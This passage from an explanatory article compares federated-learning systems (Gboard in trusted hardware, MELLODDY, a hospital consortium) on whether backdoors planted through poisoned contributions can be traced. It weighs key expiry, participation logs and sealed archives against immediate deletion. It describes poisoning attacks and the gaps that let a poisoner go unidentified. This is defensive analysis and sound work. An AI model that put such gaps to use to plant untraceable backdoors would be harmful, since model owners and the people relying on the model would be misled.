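The hardware lets an approved program read individual uploads that Google can't. Daly's team does not discuss tracing, but such a program could in principle calculate influence scores or search the raw data for poisoned records, and release only a name. It would have to be on the list before the phones upload anything, so an investigator could not write it after finding a backdoor. The policy can limit how often a program reads the data, so it would also have to allow this further use. Anyone could see from the public log that one of the permitted programs names individuals.

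The larger obstacle is that the keys expire. Daly and colleagues give an example with a 30-day limit, where six days of collecting data leave 24 days for training. Once the key manager deletes a key, nobody can read the uploads, and the key manager can also discard its records of who accessed them. A year later, an investigator could still learn from the public log which programs had permission to train the model, but not whose data had poisoned it.

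Google can currently see which encrypted uploads each round uses, which amounts to a participation record. Daly and colleagues would like to hide this in future because doing so would allow a stronger formal privacy guarantee for the same amount of noise, but it would also remove one more piece of evidence for tracing poisoned contributions.

The new design limits some attacks. In the old system, an attacker who controlled a phone could send any update. The new system computes every update on the server from the uploaded data, so an attacker can still upload invented text but can't multiply the resulting update by 100.

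All of this depends on the chips keeping their memory secret and running the stated code, which Eichner and colleagues assume they do. Their assumptions exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory access that can reveal secret data. Somebody also has to check that the published code does what Google claims. The design lets phones require a second signature from an independent auditor, but the production system that Eichner and colleagues describe did not use this option.

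Eichner and colleagues also suggest that organisations could process their combined data in trusted hardware instead of training at separate sites. Twelve hospitals would then have to upload encrypted images, which is a big step for institutions that joined so that they could keep their images on site.

The table sets the five systems side by side.

| System | What the coordinator can't see | Noise | What somebody logs | Deletion |
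|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Each update and the sum | None | Tasks, programs and permissions | Not described |
| OpenFold3 network | Raw data; method for updates not described | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Payment proof of concept | Raw data | Record level, ε from 1 to 50 | Not described | Not described |
| Swift pilot, as planned | Raw data and each bank's update | Not described | Not described | Not described |
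| Gboard in trusted hardware | The content of every upload | Central, for a whole device | Permitted programs, and uploads used in each round | Keys expire, for example after 30 days |

None of the accounts of these systems describes a procedure for tracing a backdoor to a contributor.

### Delete at once, or keep under seal?

One reason to delete updates immediately is that a single update can reveal a trade secret, as MELLODDY's figure of over 90% shows. Once a competitor learns about a compound, the company can't undo the disclosure. A sealed archive would have to be protected for years against thieves, dishonest custodians and perhaps courts, while immediate deletion leaves nothing for them to take. Deletion also keeps the promise that persuaded many contributors to join, that the coordinator would use their updates only to compute a sum.

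Supporters of sealed evidence can reply that deleting it also exposes innocent contributors. Secure aggregation across all twelve hospitals left the eleven innocent ones under suspicion with no way to clear themselves. Evidence may also deter attacks, because Kerkouche and colleagues argue that a poisoner who expects to be identified has less reason to try. Their own method, however, works only if participation changes between rounds.

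The two sides also disagree about how much risk encrypted storage adds. Eichner and colleagues maintain that storing encrypted uploads does not meaningfully increase the opportunities for attack compared with adding them up in memory immediately. That conclusion depends on their assumptions about the hardware. Researchers may find a flaw in a processor while the keys still exist, and they have far more time to do so if a key lasts for years instead of 30 days. Expiry dates are not fully reliable either, because the hardware has no trustworthy clock. An operator could give it the wrong time and keep a key usable longer than the contributors agreed to.

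One compromise is for the coordinator to keep only the signed commitments while each hospital keeps its own updates, which avoids a central archive. A commitment can be as short as 32 bytes, so twelve hospitals and 300 rounds need about 115 kilobytes (own arithmetic). An innocent hospital could clear itself by opening its own updates, and a thief who wanted all the updates would have to break into each hospital separately. But Hospital 7 could delete its copies and blame a failed disk. The consortium could agree in advance to expel any member that can't produce its updates, but this would sometimes expel an honest hospital that had poor backups.

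The right choice depends partly on how long backdoors stay hidden. A short retention period would give investigators nearly all the benefit at little risk if most backdoors were found within weeks, but only a long-lived archive would help if finding them usually took years. None of the projects described here reports finding a backdoor, so they don't show how long discovery usually takes. For twelve hospitals whose model will advise on cancer for years, keeping sealed updates seems worth the risk if the custodians are independent of each other. The case for keeping them is much weaker with millions of phones, because a culprit can return under a new account and an archive would expose far more people.
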